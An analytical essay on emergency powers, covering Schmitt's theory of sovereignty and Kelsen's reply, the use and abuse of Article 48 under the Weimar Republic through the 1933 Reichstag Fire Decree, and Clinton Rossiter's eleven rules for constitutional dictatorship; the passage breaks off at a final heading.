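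If the last step, that whoever decides is sovereign, is only a definition, then a parliament that declares emergencies is sovereign, and nothing follows about how much power it should have. But Schmitt adds a condition in *Political Theology*, where he writes that it is clear who the sovereign is if checks and balances do not hamper the decision. Where parliament can end an emergency and courts can release detainees, this condition is not met, and there may be no sovereign in his sense.

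The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in many Western democracies nobody could successfully suspend the law altogether, yet these countries plainly have legal systems. Schmitt therefore cannot mean that a legal system needs a sovereign to exist. The encyclopedia concludes that he must mean that law loses its legitimacy when no sovereign guarantees the normal situation. That claim is more debatable, and the limits of foresight do little to support it.

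### Must the decider be one person, unbound and beyond review?

Schmitt argues that because emergencies cannot be fully foreseen, power in an extreme emergency must be unlimited. But the limits of foresight do not imply that one person must decide, that no rule can bind him, or that nobody can review what he did.

McCormick points out that Schmitt's famous first sentence combines two decisions, whether an emergency exists and how to deal with it. The Romans gave these decisions to different people, as Schmitt knew from his own 1921 account of the dictatorship, but in 1922 he explicitly gave both to the sovereign.

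Schmitt seems to give the decision to one person because officials with divided powers may quarrel or leave it to one another. He also cites the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who thought that a prince who had to consult the people before suspending a law would share sovereignty with them, which Bodin considered absurd. The fear of delay is a good reason to let one person act quickly in the first hours of a crisis, but it does not explain why that person should also certify that the crisis exists.

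Lawmakers can forbid some wrong responses to an emergency even when they cannot foresee the right one. They can ban torture, for example, without knowing who the next enemy will be. Schmitt could reply that torture might one day be a state's only means of survival, but the disagreement would then be a moral one about which risks a state should accept.

Review is even less affected by the limits of foresight, because it happens afterwards. A court that examines a detention a month later can find out what the danger was and what the official knew at the time. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), Schmitt objected that judges who act after the event are always, politically speaking, too late. They are too late to help a prisoner whom soldiers have already shot, but they can still free one who is in a cell. Officials who expect to answer for their decisions may also make different ones.

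Whoever conducts the final review need not be the real sovereign, though a follower of Schmitt could argue otherwise. Someone can have the last word on one question without having it on all of them. Parliament might decide whether the emergency continues, for example, while a court decides whether a particular prisoner goes free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that people may have to obey some final decisions that are wrong, but denies that this requires a sovereign in the traditional sense.

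Schmitt's answer to most of the seven questions is the sovereign. The sovereign declares the emergency, receives the powers, chooses what to suspend and for how long, and determines what order follows. Nobody can lawfully stop him. Schmitt pays much less attention to who carries out the orders, although a president cannot suspend anything in practice if his soldiers do not act. Even a sovereign with no legal limits needs the support of a large and powerful part of society.

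### Kelsen's reply and the case for procedure

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen rejected the idea that sovereignty belongs to a person. In Schmitt's hostile summary, Kelsen treats the state as identical with its legal order. Each official's legal authority comes from a rule, whose validity comes from a higher rule, and so on up to a basic norm. For example, a minister can close a port because a statute allows it, and the statute is valid because the constitution gave parliament the power to pass it.

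On this view, an emergency does not reveal any power behind the law. A president who suspends certain rights is using a legal competence like any other if a rule authorises her to do so. Otherwise, she is acting unlawfully, even if she succeeds.

Schmitt argued that a legal rule specifies how to decide but not who should decide. He criticized John Locke for writing that the law gives authority without saying to whom. His point holds for a single rule, since a law against burglary does not name the judge. But legal systems also contain rules of competence, which determine which court tries burglars and which hears the appeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this its main objection to Schmitt's argument.

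Schmitt's stronger question is where the highest rule gets its force. For Kelsen, only a norm can make another norm valid, so the chain must end at a norm with no further legal basis. Schmitt thought that only a decision could turn a set of rules into the law of a country, and that Kelsen had solved the problem of sovereignty by denying that it existed. Schmitt is more convincing about the founding of a constitution. In February 1919, Germany had no settled rule that gave an assembly in Weimar, rather than the workers' councils, the authority to write the new one. But this only shows that someone had to decide in 1919. To conclude that someone still stood above the constitution in 1922, we must also accept that constituent power survives the founding.

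Schmitt concedes that a constitution can specify who may act in an emergency. If it can do that, it can also set a procedure for the decision. Similarly, the rules of a jury trial determine who sits on the jury, what evidence it hears and how many jurors must agree, even though nobody can write the verdict in advance. Schmitt accepts that time limits and mutual controls would make the question of sovereignty less significant, but denies that they would eliminate it.

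Schmitt also found it puzzling that a law could suspend itself. But a constitution that guarantees free assembly except during a declared emergency contains the same kind of exception as a rule that bans all vehicles except ambulances from a park. Nobody thinks the park rule suspends itself when an ambulance drives in. Schmitt might answer that "ambulance" is a much clearer word than "emergency". That is true, and it is a good reason to have a careful procedure for declaring an emergency.

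Procedures can also fail. An attack might kill most members of parliament and make the vote impossible. The constitution can provide substitutes, but a bad enough disaster would kill them too. Then Schmitt is right that no rule settles who should act. But he does not show that the person who takes charge has legal authority as well as power and perhaps a good excuse. He insisted that the exception remains within the law even when no rule governs it, an idea that Agamben later reworked into a theory of permanent exception. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus argues instead that judges and other institutions can keep emergency government under the rule of law.

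### Did Schmitt abandon the limited dictator?

McCormick argues that Schmitt's position changed considerably between the two books. In 1921, Schmitt treated the constitution as worth restoring and limited the commissarial dictator's task and term. In 1922, he set no such limits on the sovereign and wrote about ordinary legal government with something close to contempt, describing the exception as life breaking through "the crust of a mechanism that has become torpid by repetition".

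McCormick offers two explanations. Schmitt, who contributed parts of *Political Theology* to a memorial volume for the sociologist Max Weber, may have taken from Weber an interest in charisma, the personal authority of an extraordinary leader. Or he may have concluded that a limited dictator was too weak to oppose the communists, who claimed unlimited power on behalf of the proletariat. McCormick finds hints of this in the closing pages of *Dictatorship*, and thinks Schmitt went on to develop a nationalist equivalent, a president with unlimited power on behalf of the German people.

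Other evidence suggests continuity in Schmitt's thought. He still distinguished commissarial from sovereign dictatorship in the 1926 article, where he wrote that only a provisional dictatorship is conceivable while a constitution is in effect. In a note to *Political Theology*, Schwab applies the distinction to the president's powers under Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution, which let him suspend the constitution but not abolish it. Collison also sees continuity and argues that many scholars have mistaken a limited, intermediate figure in Schmitt's thought for a sovereign dictator. Schmitt himself claimed in 1958 that he had only ever argued for giving the president commissarial powers.

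The two books are also easier to reconcile than McCormick suggests, because they describe different people. The dictator in the 1921 book receives a commission, while the sovereign in the 1922 book could be the person who grants one, like the absolute king who sent out commissioners.

This answers the charge that Schmitt dropped the distinction, but not the charge that he stopped caring about the limits. In 1924 he called the president's dictatorship both commissarial and a "residue" of the National Assembly's sovereign dictatorship. By 1931 he wanted the president to counter the fragmentation of German society by party and interest group, which nobody could do in six months. McCormick reasonably concludes that the word "commissarial" by then concealed something larger than a commissarial dictatorship. Schmitt's own 1958 statement is weak evidence, since by then he had good reason to present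 his earlier work as moderate.

### Schmitt and National Socialism

Schmitt was not a Nazi before Hitler came to power, but he joined the party in 1933 and quickly became one of the most influential lawyers in the new state. That autumn he published a book in which he tried to give the one-party state a constitutional theory. In 1934 he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial. He also campaigned to remove Jewish influence from German legal scholarship.

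In the preface to the 1934 edition of *Political Theology*, Schmitt said he had cut only inessential passages. Schwab found that the cuts included favourable references to Erich Kaufmann, a Jewish former friend, although Schmitt kept positive references to some other Jewish scholars, including Kelsen.

Schmitt lost his position of power in 1936, when rivals attacked him as an opportunist who had converted to Nazism to advance his career. He then turned to international law, at first apparently to justify German expansion. After the war, the Allies detained and interrogated him but did not try him. He never repented and never held a university post again.

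Scholars disagree about whether his theory can be separated from this record. Schwab and the historian Joseph Bendersky are among those who think it can. They attribute his conduct after 1933 to ambition and value his earlier work as an analysis of what a liberal constitution needs to survive. Schwab points out that in 1932 Schmitt wanted to deny parties hostile to the constitution an equal chance to win power, because once in power they might shut out everyone else. This restriction would have applied to the Nazis as well as the communists.

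Others, including Dyzenhaus, argue that Schmitt's hostility to liberalism and his antisemitism had already disposed him to support the regime. In a 1969 essay, Ingeborg Maus argued that his theory served the interests of the propertied middle class both before and after 1933, so the supposed break in his thought hides how consistent it was.

A committed liberal can accept Schmitt's claims that rules need fairly normal conditions and that somebody must judge when those conditions have failed. His claim that nobody may review the ruler's decision is harder to defend. In the summer of 1934 Hitler had dozens of people shot, and his cabinet then passed a law declaring the killings lawful defence of the state. If the leader alone judges both the danger and the remedy, a lawyer has no legal ground to object. This does not prove that the theory led Schmitt to defend the killings, since many German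 lawyers with quite different theories also served the regime.

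## Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution

Article 48 was the emergency clause of the German constitution of 1919. It let the president take whatever measures were necessary when public order was in serious danger, and it let the Reichstag, the elected national parliament, cancel those measures. Presidents used it against armed revolts in the early 1920s, to pass budgets from 1930, and on 28 February 1933 to suspend civil liberties throughout the country. The Reichstag's power to cancel emergency measures had already failed in July 1930, because the president could dissolve parliament.

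### The clauses

*The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives most of the text in English. Paragraph 1 let the president use the army against a state, such as Prussia or Bavaria, that failed in its legal duties to the nation. Paragraph 2, the general emergency power, let him take the measures necessary to restore public order and security if they were "seriously disturbed or endangered". To do so, he could temporarily suspend seven articles, which protected personal liberty, the home, private communications, free expression, assembly, association and property.

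The word "endangered" in Article 48 let the president act before any disturbance had occurred, and no one had to declare an emergency first. According to Endo's *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung* (2024), the liberal lawyer Hugo Preuß, who wrote most of the constitution, argued in 1923 that the president had the authority to act whenever danger arose. The measures therefore had no formal beginning, and the article set no date for their end.

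The drafters relied on other checks. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign every presidential order and resign if the Reichstag withdrew its confidence. Paragraph 3 required the president to inform the Reichstag of his measures without delay and to revoke them if the Reichstag demanded it. Paragraph 5 left the details to a future national law.

The Reichstag never passed that law. In 1923 Preuß was content to wait, because the law would limit the president while the republic was still fighting for survival. In April 1924 Germany's professors of constitutional law, meeting in Jena, agreed that the law was urgent. Preuß came to the same view in May 1925, a few weeks after voters elected the former field marshal Paul von Hindenburg as president. He also wanted to delete paragraph 4, which gave state governments their own provisional emergency power. Bavaria had used it in 1922 to resist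 a national law for the protection of the republic.

Without an implementing law, the president's powers grew through practice. In 1921 Schmitt wrote that "measures" were purely practical acts and could not be legislation, but the Königsberg law professor Albert Hensel (1930), in *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Notverordnung*, called it almost undisputed that the president could decree anything that a national statute might contain. The meaning of "public order" also expanded. Hensel cites decrees from 1923 and 1924 on foreign currency, small coins and fees for leaving the country, although Time's *GERMANY*, a report from July 1930, counted 138 uses of the article by President Ebert and claimed that each responded to a riot, insurrection or putsch.

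### Did the list protect the other articles?

The constitution named seven articles that the president could suspend. The prevailing view, as Schmitt described it, was that the president therefore had to obey all the others. He could suspend free expression to ban a newspaper, for example, but could not violate Article 159, which protected trade unions.

In 1921 Schmitt found the paragraph contradictory. Its first sentence seemed to let the president use poison gas on cities, so he thought it absurd for the second to assure the president that he could permit newspaper bans. In a 1924 lecture at Jena, later added to *Dictatorship* as an appendix, Schmitt offered a way to reconcile the two sentences. Suspending an article removes its protection generally for a period, but a president can also leave the article in force and depart from it in a particular case. Schmitt argued that the list of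 articles in the second sentence restricted only suspension. On this reading, the president could not suspend Article 159, but he could close one union's office in a town where fighting had broken out.

Schmitt also held that the president could not replace the constitution and had to preserve the institutions that Article 48 itself needed, namely his own office, a cabinet to countersign and a Reichstag to supervise. He could not postpone elections or interfere with the right to vote. In Schmitt's terms, the president's power was still a commissarial dictatorship.

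Schmitt's two main arguments were that governments already departed from unlisted articles and that Preuß's first draft had contained the general power without any list. But the government's practice may have been unlawful. The drafting history also supports him less than he claimed, since Endo thinks the deliberations of the committee that added the list cast doubt on an unlimited power. And a president who makes enough individual exceptions to an article has in effect suspended it. *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (2010) reports that Schmitt and his fellow speaker Erwin Jacobi would allow exceptions to the constitution's rule-of-law provisions when needed to save its "political substance", a phrase that leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever applies it.

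Few of the professors at Jena were persuaded. Preuß had himself written in 1923 that the president could override obstacles in individual cases, but in 1925 he took a stricter view. He argued that the president could use powers that normally belonged to other authorities, but could not suspend any article that Article 48 did not list or hand his power to the army. He warned that a broad reading would let someone use a clause meant to protect the constitution to undermine it.

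Schmitt noticed a more serious weakness in 1924. After the Reichstag was dissolved, nobody could dismiss the cabinet or demand the withdrawal of a decree until the new Reichstag met. A standing committee of the Reichstag remained in place, but it had neither power. Schmitt thought legal scholars should identify any abuse of this gap but not invent new safeguards by reinterpreting the constitution.

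### How the president defeated the check

In July 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, who led a minority government, needed new taxes to cover a deficit. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected a central part of his bill by 256 votes to 204. Hindenburg then imposed the measures by decree under Article 48. Two days later the Reichstag voted by 236 to 221 to cancel the decrees, and they lapsed as the constitution required. Brüning immediately read out an order from Hindenburg dissolving the Reichstag.

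On 26 July Hindenburg issued a new decree with essentially the same taxes, and this time he included the budget. The standing committee concluded on 6 August that it had no power to cancel the decree, as Schmitt had predicted. The election was on 14 September, close to the end of the sixty days that the constitution allowed, and the new Reichstag met only in October.

Freymuth, one of the decree's critics at the time, argued in the *Berliner Tageblatt* that economic difficulties could never justify the use of Article 48. Hensel disagreed because a collapse of the state's finances would also disrupt public order. He was more troubled by the dissolution of the Reichstag. The emergency Hindenburg relied on was partly the lack of a parliament, which he had caused himself. The new Reichstag could still cancel the decree, but by then officials would have collected taxes under it for months, and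 cancellation alone would not undo this.

Hensel nevertheless concluded that the decree was constitutional. He treated the president as a counterweight to parliament, with an equal claim to the voters' trust, and saw no reason to doubt that Hindenburg and Brüning were loyal to the constitution. He admitted that the precedent could become "dangerous" in other circumstances. Relying on loyalty is a weak safeguard, since a check on emergency power matters most when those who hold it are not loyal.

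Soon the threat of dissolution alone was enough to protect decrees from repeal. When Hindenburg issued more financial decrees on 1 December 1930, United Press Association's *Political Crisis Occurs in Germany* reported that the government was relying on the parties' fear of another election. The Social Democrats had brought the successful repeal motion in July, but on 6 December they voted against repeal because, according to Weimarer Republik's chronology *December 1930*, it could have led to another dissolution. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index of the Reichstag's proceedings records that the repeal motions failed by 292 votes to 254. In September 1932 Hindenburg dissolved another Reichstag, openly citing the danger that it would demand the repeal of a decree.

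Article 25 allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag only once for the same reason, but a president could easily find a new reason. The constitution did not stop him from dissolving a Reichstag that had just cancelled his decree, or from reissuing the decree while no Reichstag existed. A single sentence could have closed this gap, like the one in France's present constitution that forbids the president to dissolve the National Assembly while using his emergency powers under Article 16.

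The countersignature failed for a related reason. The president appointed and dismissed the chancellor, so a chancellor with no majority in the Reichstag depended on the president and had little reason to refuse to sign. The Reichstag could call a popular vote to remove the president by a two-thirds majority, but if the president won, he gained a new term and the Reichstag was automatically dissolved.

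One can object that the real problem was the Reichstag, whose members could agree to reject a budget but not to pass one. A better Article 48 would have given Brüning a stronger reason to look for a majority, though it would not have given him one. Time reported that the Social Democratic leader Rudolf Breitscheid told Brüning in the chamber that the party had practically been running after him to reach a compromise.

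### Schmitt and Kelsen on the guardian

If the Reichstag could not enforce the limits of Article 48, the State Court might have, but only in certain cases. It heard disputes between the national government and the states, and it could try a president only if two-thirds of the Reichstag voted to charge him. An ordinary majority could not ask it to strike down an emergency decree.

Schmitt approved of this. In *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931), he argued that the president, rather than a court, should protect the constitution. A court can apply a clear rule to facts, he reasoned, but when people disagree about what the constitution means, there is no such rule. Judges who settle these disputes are making political decisions without having been elected. The president was elected by the whole people for seven years, which Schmitt thought placed him above the parties. He compared the office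 to the "neutral power" that the French liberal Benjamin Constant had assigned to a constitutional monarch.

Kelsen, who had helped design Austria's constitutional court and served on it, replied the same year in *Who Should Be the Guardian of the Constitution?* His main objection was that nobody should be the judge in his own case. Under Article 48, the president and his cabinet were among the people most likely to violate the constitution, so they could not also be its guardians. Kelsen also doubted that a president who owed his election to party campaigns would be neutral. Schmitt himself held that no rule fully settles a case. Kelsen argued that all judging is then partly political, and that this is no reason to exclude courts from constitutional disputes in particular.

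Kelsen's argument is stronger. Hindenburg was not neutral in the dispute between Brüning and the Reichstag in July 1930. The dispute was over his own decrees, and he ended it by dissolving the Reichstag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Schmitt's defence of the constitution in these years is sometimes hard to distinguish from a call for a more authoritarian one. But Kelsen still had to show that a court would stand up to a president in practice.

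### Prussia goes to court

On 20 July 1932 Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that made Chancellor Franz von Papen commissioner for Prussia, by far the largest state. Papen dismissed Prussia's elected government, claiming that it could not or would not control political violence. The legal magazine JUSTICE recounts that the Prussian ministers took the case to the State Court in Leipzig. Schmitt was one of the lawyers who argued for the national government.

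The court refused to halt the takeover while it considered the case, and ruled on 25 October. It held that Prussia had not failed in its duties, so Hindenburg could not rely on paragraph 1. But it accepted that public order was in danger and that paragraph 2 therefore let him temporarily transfer the Prussian ministers' powers to a commissioner. He could not remove the ministers from office or take away their right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states.

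The ruling came close to Preuß's position of 1925, since it let the president take over other authorities' work but not abolish them. In practice, Papen kept control of the police and the civil service, though the ministers retained their titles. Kelsen's supporters could point out that judges had reviewed a presidential decree and found part of it unlawful, which Schmitt had thought courts should not do. Schmitt's supporters could answer that the ruling came three months late and changed little. The delay was partly the court's choice, because it could have reinstated the ministers in July until it decided the case.

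### The decree of 28 February 1933

The Reichstag building burned on the night of 27 February 1933. The next day Hindenburg signed the *President's Ordinance to Protect Nation and State* (1933), usually called the Reichstag Fire Decree, which Hitler countersigned as chancellor. It cited paragraph 2 and the need to combat communist violence, and suspended all seven listed articles "for the time being". The police could now detain people, search homes, open letters and ban newspapers and meetings beyond the ordinary limits of the law.

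The long dispute over the unlisted articles mattered little for this part of the decree, because even on the strictest reading the president could suspend these seven. Suspending them for everyone in Germany arguably went further than a fire in Berlin made necessary, but the courts generally accepted the president's judgment of what was necessary. No Reichstag was sitting, since Hindenburg had dissolved it on 1 February.

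The decree also let the national cabinet take over the powers of any state that failed to restore order. The cabinet did not need to do this in Prussia, because the 1932 takeover had already put the state's police under national control. The Reichstag elected in March did not cancel the decree, which stayed in force until 1945. It passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself.

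### What the collapse proves

Schmitt's defenders conclude that the republic's leaders were too cautious. In 1932 Schmitt was involved in an emergency plan for Hindenburg to dissolve the Reichstag and delay the next election beyond the constitution's sixty-day limit. Hindenburg never carried it out. On this view, Hindenburg could have kept Hitler out of power by breaking that one rule, and the constitution fell because he obeyed it. Endo points out that in 1924 Schmitt had himself ruled out any such delay.

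The plan might have worked, but it depended entirely on the judgment of President Hindenburg, who appointed Hitler in January 1933 and signed the Reichstag Fire Decree a month later. This is the strongest evidence for Kelsen's side, which takes the collapse to show the danger of making the holder of emergency powers the guardian of the constitution. It does not show that a court would have saved the republic, since the State Court's ruling in the Prussia case left Papen in control.

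*German Constitutional Law and Doctrine on State of Emergency* recommends that a constitution define precisely what counts as an emergency. A tighter definition might have prevented the budget decree of 1930, but probably not the decree of 1933, because many definitions would cover an arson attack on parliament that the government blamed on a planned uprising. Endo defends the article's existence, arguing that the republic would have fallen sooner without such powers. Rossiter used the German case to work out conditions for using emergency powers safely.

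The Reichstag's right to cancel was also weak because a decree under Article 48 stayed in force until a majority voted against it. A Reichstag that was frightened or not sitting therefore had the same effect as one that approved, and a ban on dissolution would not have cured this. If each decree had expired after a few weeks unless the Reichstag voted to renew it, Hindenburg would have needed a sitting parliament to keep his measures of July 1930 in force. That rule would not have stopped Hitler after the election of March 1933, when he had a majority willing to vote for whatever he asked.

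## Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter argued that democracies need emergency rule and should set strict terms for it. He compared the crisis governments of Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and drew eleven rules from them. He used the title phrase for a temporary concentration of government power whose only purpose is to end a crisis and restore normal government.

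### Altering a government in order to restore it

Ogden (1949), in *Book Reviews and Notices*, presents the argument largely in Rossiter's own words. Rossiter held that a constitutional democracy's complex system of government is designed for peaceful conditions and often cannot cope with a great national crisis. In a crisis the government must therefore change temporarily, as much as necessary to overcome the danger and restore normal conditions. The altered government may in some cases be an outright dictatorship, but its only purpose must be to preserve the state's independence, its constitutional order and the people's liberties. Rossiter called it an "inescapable truth" that a government cannot survive if it rules out dictatorship even when the nation is in mortal danger.

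In Schmitt's terms, Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship is commissarial, since the dictator must restore the existing constitution. But Rossiter's limit on the dictator's power depends on the danger. "Whatever degree is necessary" might mean closing a few roads or suspending most of the constitution, and someone has to judge how much is necessary.

Rossiter also moves quickly from the claim that ordinary government is often too slow to the claim that a crisis requires something close to dictatorship. A parliament can keep sitting while giving ministers wide discretion by ordinary statute, and much of the criticism of the book concerns this intermediate option.

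### Three forms of crisis government

Rossiter distinguished three forms of crisis government. In one, executive dictatorship, the executive takes over and usually relies on the army, as in France's state of siege. Under an 1878 law, only parliament could normally declare a state of siege, and if the president did so while parliament was away, both chambers had to meet two days later. The state of siege that began in August 1914 gave the army the police powers of the civil authorities and lasted until October 1919, almost a year after the fighting stopped. Article 48 and Abraham Lincoln's conduct in the spring of 1861 belong in the same group. Lincoln raised troops, blockaded the southern ports and let the army hold prisoners without bringing them before a judge, and Congress approved most of this only afterward.

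In a legislative dictatorship, parliament passes an enabling act, a statute that lends its lawmaking power to the executive. The American example comes from the Great Depression. *Powers of the President during Crises* (Smith and Cotter, 1960) describes how Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks a few days after taking office in March 1933, declaring that hoarding and currency speculation had created a national emergency. Congress then passed the Bank Conservation Act, which let the president control foreign exchange and payments in wartime or "any other period of national emergency".

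A war government directs a whole society's effort in a major war. In May 1940, the British parliament passed an act in one day that let ministers require people to place themselves, their services and their property at the government's disposal. Winston Churchill led a coalition of the main parties and still had to answer to the House of Commons, where he defeated a motion of no confidence in July 1942. However, parliament kept extending its own term, so Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945.

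### The eleven rules

Ogden notes that the rules cover how a constitutional dictatorship begins, operates and ends. The table restates each rule in plain words and lists the questions from the opening section that it answers.

| Stage | Rule | Question | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 1. Begin only if this is necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitution. | Who declares it, and on what ground | Partly. The danger may be visible, but its seriousness is a matter of judgment. |
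| Starting | 2. Those who will hold the powers must not take the decision to begin. | Who declares it; who receives the powers | Yes, from the record of the decision. |
| Starting | 3. Make specific provision at the outset for ending it. | For how long | Yes, by reading the declaration or statute. |
| Conducting | 4. Keep every use of power, and every reorganisation of government, within constitutional or legal requirements. | What is suspended | Mostly. A lawyer can look for the legal basis. |
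| Conducting | 5. Invade no right and change no procedure more than the crisis absolutely requires. | What is suspended | Rarely at the time, because the government holds most of the evidence. |
| Conducting | 6. Adopt no measure that is permanent in character or effect. | For how long; what follows | The character, yes. The effect may take years to appear. |
| Conducting | 7. Include people from every part of the citizenry that wants to defend the constitution. | Who receives the powers | Partly. The names are public, but people may dispute who counts as a defender. |
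| Conducting | 8. Make someone ultimately responsible for every action. | What follows | Partly. A procedure may exist that nobody uses. |
| Ending | 9. Those who hold the powers must not decide when to end it. | Who can stop it | Yes, from the constitution or statute. |
| Ending | 10. Do not continue past the end of the crisis. | For how long | For a flood, yes. For a depression or a terrorist threat, hardly. |
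| Ending | 11. Return as completely as possible to the conditions that existed before. | What follows | For laws and offices, yes. For official habits, only slowly. |

Rossiter's rules about who decides are the easiest to check because the decisions are documented. In July 1930, anyone could see that President Hindenburg had both judged that an emergency existed and used the emergency powers himself. It was much harder to tell whether a budget deficit made his decrees necessary.

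Documents can also mislead, so an outsider has to ask whether the body that grants emergency powers could have refused. The Reichstag, rather than Hitler's cabinet, passed the Enabling Act of March 1933, and the act was set to expire on 1 April 1937. On paper, it therefore satisfied the rules that a dictator must not appoint himself and that emergency powers must have a planned end. But the government had already arrested or driven out the Communist deputies, stormtroopers stood in the hall during the vote, and by 1937 the Reichstag that renewed the act consisted of Hitler's supporters.

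The rule that no right should suffer more than the crisis requires depends heavily on the government's good faith. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, accepting the army's claim of military necessity. In the 1980s researchers showed that government lawyers had withheld intelligence reports contradicting the army, so the judges had applied something like Rossiter's test to evidence selected by the government whose actions they were reviewing.

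The rule about making provision for an ending is also ambiguous. It could require a fixed date, or only a procedure by which someone may end the emergency, like the Reichstag's right of repeal, which Hindenburg defeated.

The rules also barely address the people who carry out the orders. The requirement to include people from every part of the citizenry applies to those who run the emergency government, such as the Labour ministers in Churchill's cabinet. It does not cover what a soldier or clerk should do with an order that breaks one of the other ten rules.

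### Nobody to enforce them

Rossiter set standards for judging an emergency government but did not assign any body to apply them. In the American case he relied mainly on Congress. Smith and Cotter report that he wanted it to have the final say on whether an emergency existed or had ended, and that he placed great faith in its investigating committees. He hoped Congress would be backed by what Ogden summarises as an active, informed and vigilant people. He gave the courts no clear role in the book, and in a later study he called the Supreme Court impotent as an overseer of the war powers.

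Two other political scientists of the period had similar lists but trusted different institutions. Frederick Watkins, who had studied Weimar's emergency powers, thought it unrealistic to expect a majority controlled by the government to supervise it. He preferred review by judges but regretted its slowness. Carl Friedrich gave the courts an indefinite role as a kind of conscience, but thought that ultimately only the people's own determination could keep emergency powers to their purpose.

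Watkins's objection is strong in a parliamentary system, where ministers lead the majority that is supposed to control them. It is weaker in the United States, where the president's opponents may control Congress. Even there, legislators of either party may be afraid to vote against a popular president during a war.

The Philippine Supreme Court considered Rossiter's rules in *G.R. No. 171396* (2006). In February of that year, President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo had declared a national emergency, citing a conspiracy between rebel soldiers and communists. Police arrested demonstrators without warrants and searched a newspaper's offices at one in the morning. In its May ruling, the court quoted all eleven rules but based its decision on how the Philippine constitution divides power among the president, Congress and the courts.

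On that basis the court held that Arroyo could declare an emergency and call out the army, but could not issue decrees with the force of law or take over private utilities without authority from Congress. It also struck down part of an order against "acts of terrorism", because no statute defined such acts, which would have left the president free to define them herself.

The judges were much more cautious in reviewing whether the danger justified the declaration. They asked only whether the president had acted arbitrarily, and accepted the government's account because the challengers had offered nothing to refute it. The case suggests that courts can enforce rules about who holds a power more readily than rules about how much power a crisis requires. The ruling also came too late to affect the emergency, which Arroyo had already ended.

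### Is it a dictatorship, and is it Roman?

Several reviewers disliked Rossiter's vocabulary. Wilfrid Harrison, reviewing the book in the *Spectator* in 1948 under the title *Crisis Government*, thought the word "dictatorship" gave emergency government an undeserved bad name. He argued that a political system remains democratic as long as the government remains responsible, however much discretion ministers have. Dean's *Presidential Powers in Times of Emergency* (2002) reports that Rossiter himself accepted that no American government had been a true constitutional dictatorship and called his use of the term for the United States "convenient hyperbole".

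Smith and Cotter developed this objection further. They surveyed the emergency powers that Congress gave the executive between 1933 and 1955 and found that the two branches usually cooperated. The president normally claimed powers of his own only where Congress had failed to provide any. They argued that "constitutional dictatorship" implies that a country must suspend its constitutional processes, whereas Britain and the United States had survived two world wars without doing so. They preferred the historian Charles McIlwain's distinction between limited and weak government. Under this approach, ministers can have large powers if they follow legal procedures and answer to the voters.

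On Labor Day 1942 Roosevelt told Congress that if it did not repeal certain limits on price controls by 1 October, he would treat them as repealed. Smith and Cotter regard such episodes as the "pathology" of emergency government and warn against generalising from them. William Quirk, who introduced the 2002 edition of Rossiter's book, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued that presidents' conduct in the Civil War, the Depression and both world wars shows that the constitution has been suspended, and complained that American law schools teach that it never is.

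Smith and Cotter describe most of the American and British record better than Rossiter does, because legislatures granted most of the powers and could have withdrawn them. But their test of responsibility to voters is hard to apply to wartime Britain, which went ten years without a general election. Rossiter's harsher term, "dictatorship", at least draws attention to what citizens have given up, but it puts a bank closure and a military tribunal in the same category, a criticism Ogden also makes.

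The word "dictatorship" came from Rome, as did part of the authority of Rossiter's book. Smith and Cotter suspect that theorists adopted the Roman dictatorship out of inertia, as an old, respectable and safely ambiguous doctrine. The legal scholar Rudenstine returned to the book 65 years after its publication in *Roman Roots for an Imperial Presidency* (2013), whose title links Rossiter's Roman model to the modern presidency.

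The analogy between Roman dictators and American presidents is strained, even by Rossiter's own rules. Roman dictators decided for themselves when their work was done, which he forbids. Unlike them, an American president commands a permanent professional army and remains in office after the emergency ends. The rule that a consul could not name himself dictator carries over, but Lincoln broke its modern equivalent in 1861 when he both judged the danger and took the emergency powers.

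None of this refutes Rossiter's rules, since it is sensible to bar leaders from deciding whether an emergency justifies their own extra powers, whether or not the Romans did so. But if custom restrained the Roman dictators, as Mark Wilson argues, their record is not evidence that a written list of rules will restrain presidents.

### Rossiter's warnings about habit

Rossiter defended constitutional dictatorship but also called it a dangerous thing, in pages that *Is America at Risk of "Constitutional Dictatorship"?* (2018) reproduces. He thought citizens should always fear a declaration of martial law or an enabling act, and should sometimes bitterly resist it. The most obvious danger was that the dictatorship would become permanent and cease to be constitutional. He also warned that its institutions were well suited to a coup or, less dramatically, to helping an entrenched group block every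 lawful and electoral attempt to remove it.

Rossiter expected emergency powers to do some damage even when everyone behaved well. No constitutional government, he wrote, had used them without some permanent increase in the power of the state. Officials are also more likely to abuse their authority in a crisis. And each use of emergency rule is an admission that ordinary institutions could not protect the country, which may make people more willing to do without those institutions next time.

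These warnings conflict with Rossiter's own requirement that a country return as completely as possible to its earlier condition. If every emergency leaves the government with some extra power, a country can follow the rules fairly well each time and still end up far from where it began. Dean, a former counsel to President Nixon writing nine months after the attacks of September 2001, found this gradual loss of democracy the most chilling part of Rossiter's history. He proposed revising the emergency statutes before the next attack, and cited the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance and policing law that Congress passed weeks after the 2001 attacks, as an example of what legislators do in haste.

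By 1960, American emergency legislation already showed signs of becoming routine. Smith and Cotter wrote that emergency government had become the norm for constitutional states in the twentieth century, and their survey of statutes found emergencies that Congress had labelled "serious", "intensified", "acute" and "unlimited". Agamben later made the permanence of the exception his main criticism of Rossiter.

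The rule that a constitutional dictatorship must not outlast the crisis also assumes that the government wants the crisis to end. Antal (2025), in *Concepts and Dangers of Authoritarian Law and Politics*, argues that authoritarian populists often prefer to manage a crisis indefinitely, because doing so lets them rule by exceptional measures and treat opponents as enemies. Such a government could prolong an emergency for years without breaking the rule, because the crisis would not be over.

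### Many small dictators

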